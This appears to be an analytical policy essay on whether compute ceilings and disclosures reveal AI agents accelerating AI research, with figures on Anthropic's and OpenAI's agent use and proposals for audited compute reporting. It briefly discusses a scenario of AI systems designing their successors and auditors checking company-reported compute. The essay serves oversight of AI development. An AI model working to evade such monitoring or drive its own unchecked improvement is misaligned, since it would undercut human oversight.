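People who discuss these ceilings often run three claims together: that a developer could run many agents, that it does run many, and that its research is faster because of them. Each claim requires the one before it, so the probability of the last is a product:

P(faster because of agents) = P(could run many) × P(does, if it could) × P(faster, if it does)

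If an outsider gives these three claims probabilities of 90%, 30% and 30%, the chance that agents are speeding up research is 8.1%. A high ceiling can make the first claim certain, which raises that chance only to 9%, while a ceiling low enough to refute the first claim lowers it to zero. A high ceiling is therefore very weak evidence that agents are speeding up research, but a low one can be strong evidence that they are not.

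The second claim needs evidence about use, such as Anthropic's index of its own research. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The third claim needs evidence about results, because use can grow a lot without a matching change in results. For example, OpenAI's agent running time per researcher grew 11-fold in 2026. But according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

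Taken at face value, the two figures mean progress was 17% faster. But they come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, and OpenAI also had many more chips by the later one, so agents may account for all, some or none of the difference. The same article reports that OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI wrote in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use.

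### Where a ceiling is informative

A ceiling can be used to test a claim about a workforce. For example, a start-up with 50,000 H100e might announce that it has a million research agents working around the clock. Its chips could run 60,000 agents at Kimi K3's rate of 1.2 per H100e, or 1.15 million at the highest rate measured for the smaller DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 23 per H100e. The claim can therefore be true only if the agents run a fairly small model at low speed and the start-up uses nearly all its chips for them. Otherwise, most of the million agents would be idle.

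A ceiling is also more informative for developers with few chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If all three paid the same price for compute, the two Chinese companies together would have had less than about 120,000 H100e when Anthropic had 1.19 million. At Kimi K3's rate, 30,000 busy agents need 25,000 H100e. Anthropic could easily spare that, since it is 2% of its compute, but it is more than a fifth of what the two smaller companies would have had together.

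Export controls could lower the ceilings of such developers further. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would run at most about 900 agents with a model like Kimi K3. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The first estimate is more relevant to agents, because they can run on clusters too small for a large training run. Strict enforcement would therefore cut the country's ceiling by only about a fifth, though a laboratory that rents most of its chips would lose far more. ChinaTalk doubts that the rule will be strictly enforced.

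A low ceiling limits the number of agents more than it limits new ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, that were used in two well-known open models. He estimated how much compute each had taken to develop and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of innovation dramatically, although the requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations double every year. A company with a few hundred good agents and experiments that need little compute might still speed up its research.

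For the largest developers, a ceiling is most useful for judging how fast they could expand after a jump in capability. Suppose a new model can do research tasks that the previous one couldn't, and its developer raises the share of its compute running research agents from 5% to 50%. It can then run ten times as many agents without buying more chips. Buying enough chips for the same expansion would take about 20 months if its compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. Reassigning existing chips could take weeks, since OpenAI found other uses for most of the chips it took from Astra within about a week.

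Managers do move compute between projects without the agreement of senior researchers. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google cut the compute of one of Noam Shazeer's teams in favour of another project, less than two years after paying $2.7 billion to bring him back. He soon left for OpenAI, so a developer that moves chips may also lose researchers, which a chip count does not show.

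For this purpose, the ceiling should count only chips that are already running, because companies announce data centres that they later cancel or shrink, as a founder of the AI company Cohere complains in the same article. The room for expansion also depends on how much compute agents already use, as well as on the total. If R&D gets half of a developer's compute and agents already use 25% of the total, the developer can only double the number of agents before the R&D half is used up.

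### Latent capacity as a warning

Some people treat a large ceiling as a reason to act before any acceleration is visible. Their best argument comes from a scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which AI systems design their own successors. According to The Decoder's summary, compute would then be the only limit on the pace of progress. If that happened, a ceiling that no developer had come near would become a rough forecast as quickly as the developer could reassign its chips. Toner and colleagues also warn that such scenarios may be difficult to rule out in advance.

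A bound like Anthropic's whole-fleet ceiling, which is over a hundred times its observed count, can also be read as showing almost nothing about acceleration. A company about to expand suddenly and a company that has run out of useful work for its agents would both have such a ceiling. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers also gave no indication of when OpenAI's agents would work as many hours as its researchers, which happened about eight months after the estimate was published.

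The second reading is right about what the ceiling proves, but the first can hold even if the ceiling proves little. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 if agents suddenly took over most research. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of that happening is above 1%. A large ceiling doesn't raise the chance, but it means an outsider can't dismiss the possibility, as they reasonably could for a company able to run only 900 agents. The ceiling can therefore help decide which developers to watch.

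Whether a large ceiling justifies a precaution depends on how much the precaution burdens the company. Regular reporting is a light burden, so a large ceiling may be reason enough to ask for it. Limiting a company's research compute is a much heavier one, and it ought to rest on evidence that agents are doing much of the research or speeding it up. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional rule of this type, in which policymakers would specify which automated research activities are dangerous and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research that makes automation safer.

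Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants developers to start slowing down as soon as possible rather than wait for better evidence. But the first step he proposes is also reporting, with companies publishing how they use their compute and outside auditors checking the figures. People can support that step even if they disagree about how much a large ceiling matters.

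### Growth in chips and better outside signs

A rising chip estimate may reveal no more than a single estimate about whether agents do much of a developer's research. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, but demand for its products would lead us to expect rapid growth whether or not agents do any research. Epoch AI attributes the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their rapidly rising revenue and funding. If the chance that a developer's compute triples in a year is 90% when agents do much of its research and 80% when they do little, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, no better than that of the single estimate.

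Compute also grows too slowly for even an exact chip count to reveal the change in agent use. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values that use at the prices customers pay. Use that doubles every month grows eightfold in three months, while compute that quadruples every year grows by about 40%.

Benchmark results can provide far stronger evidence about acceleration than any chip count. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers an upward bend in those results the clearest signal. If agents had doubled the pace of progress, a capability index that used to rise 14 points a year should now rise about 28. A measured rise of 16 would then be very unlikely, but it would be quite likely if agents had changed little. If those probabilities were 2% and 30%, the likelihood ratio would be 15 to 1 against a doubling.

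But a bend in the trend of AI progress wouldn't show what caused it. Epoch AI dates the last one to early 2024, when agents could do little research, so other causes can produce one. To find the cause, an outsider has to compare the change in progress with the growth of compute and staff over the same period. A chip estimate helps with that comparison. If a developer's models improve much faster than the growth in its compute and staff can explain, it has probably found a better way to do research.

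Todd also watches compute prices, because rapidly improving algorithms would make each chip more valuable. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by Hindustan Times. But growing customer demand would also raise prices, so prices have much the same weakness as a sign of acceleration as the chip count.

In November 2026 OpenAI published another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than compute alone for measuring acceleration, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But perplexity covers only pre-training. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost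 three years apart, when most of the progress came from later stages of training, and then a jump between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Someone who relied on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in that period, and might now mistake a shift of effort back to pre-training for an acceleration.

### Disclosures that would replace the bound

Developers could replace most of the calculation by publishing three numbers from their own records.

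| Disclosure | What it would replace | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on internal agents | The assumed 5%, 50% or 100% | Whether the agents' work is useful |
| Agent-hours per day | Agents per H100e, taken from benchmarks of other models | How much an agent achieves in an hour |
| Tokens by research activity | A single average for an agent's worth | The quality of the results |

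Suppose a developer with 3 million H100e reports that internal agents use 4% of its compute and run for 400,000 hours a day. That is 120,000 H100e for an average of about 16,700 agents running at once, or 7.2 H100e each. An outsider could calculate this without guessing the model's size or speed. A breakdown of tokens by activity would show whether the agents spend their time watching training runs or designing experiments, which matters because their success rates differ so much between tasks.

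*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, contains the most detailed proposal for such reporting. One of its 14 proposed metrics, the distribution of compute usage, would replace the assumed share. A company would report how much compute it uses for each stage of training, for evaluation and experiments, for internal inference such as research agents, and for serving customers.

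Comparing internal with external inference helps separate automation from ordinary growth. If both triple, the company has just grown. If internal inference grows ninefold while external inference triples, the company has probably changed how it does research. Chan and colleagues note that the split could also shift because inference became more efficient or because investors wanted more revenue. They consider the metric fairly easy to collect, since companies already track compute closely. They also consider it very sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity to competitors.

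Three of the other metrics would help interpret the compute figures. The first is how researchers divide their time, which would show whether they were moving from writing code to reviewing what agents had written. The second is compute's share of total R&D spending, which should rise as agents take over people's work, though a larger training run would also raise it. The third is the number of researchers, which outsiders can partly track through public profiles. Falling headcount at a growing company would be a striking sign of automation, but steady headcount would be only weak evidence against it, because Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable as long as some of the work still depends on them.

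Because competitors could exploit the most sensitive figures, the paper recommends that governments develop confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals. In the meantime, third parties could estimate the compute split and headcount from public sources. OpenAI goes further in its November report, arguing that laboratories should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

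Even accurate figures could fail to show when research speeds up. Chan and colleagues warn that most of their metrics measure automation only after it has happened, and that the relationship between automation and progress may be highly non-linear. Agents could do nearly all the work at a company while progress still depended on people choosing the research direction. If agents then learned to do that too, research might speed up dramatically with hardly any change in the share of compute they used.

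### Checking what companies report

The companies would collect these numbers themselves, and a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated. Lifland says an auditor has to check that the compute it can see does what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. An outside chip estimate helps with the second check, because a developer whose disclosed total fell far short of the estimate would need to explain the gap. But it would catch only large omissions, because Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is so wide that a total leaving out 10% of the fleet could easily still fall within it.

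*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log of every job on a company's chips and a public summary, perhaps every two weeks. For internal inference, the log would record the model, the tokens and any research jobs an agent started, so an auditor could count agents from it. Readers could not do the same from the paper's example of a public summary, because it includes research agents in a larger item for all research that makes models more capable. Even the category of internal inference combines coding agents with evaluations and the text that models generate for their own training.

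They also estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to evade the audit. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the share that agents seem to use at OpenAI. An audit good enough to enforce a limit on research compute might therefore be too coarse to count research agents.

### What Anthropic's July figures allow

Anthropic has come closest to publishing the missing share. It reported that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute, and 12% of the AI-driven part, in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company called these figures conservative. If compute helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the caveat that some safety research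 depends more on people than on chips.

The press accounts of Anthropic's figures don't include AI-driven R&D as a share of the company's compute, and no other laboratory seems to have published such a share by late November 2026. The two percentages do set a limit, however. Let a be the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven R&D, and x the percentage that safety got of the rest:

6 = 12 × a + x × (1 − a)

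Since x can't be negative, a can be at most one half, or about 57% after allowing for rounding. The figures do little to narrow a down below that limit. Suppose R&D takes half of Anthropic's compute. If AI-driven work used 1% of the company's total compute, that was 2% of its R&D compute, and safety got 5.9% of the remaining R&D compute. If AI-driven work used 20% of the total, that was 40% of R&D compute, and safety got 2% of the remainder. The second case is a little harder to believe, because safety's share would have been six times as high in AI-driven work as in the rest, but it is far from impossible.

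The share may also include more than the agents' own inference, because the compute for AI-driven R&D could include chips on which agents ran their experiments. If so, the agents' inference took less than *a*. Safety's share is not a guide to the pace of research either. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), extra safety compute delays new capabilities if it comes from capability research, but does not change their dates if it would otherwise have served customers.

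If Anthropic published the share of its compute that goes to AI-driven R&D, with the agents' inference and their experiments listed separately, a measurement would replace the least certain step in calculating its ceiling.
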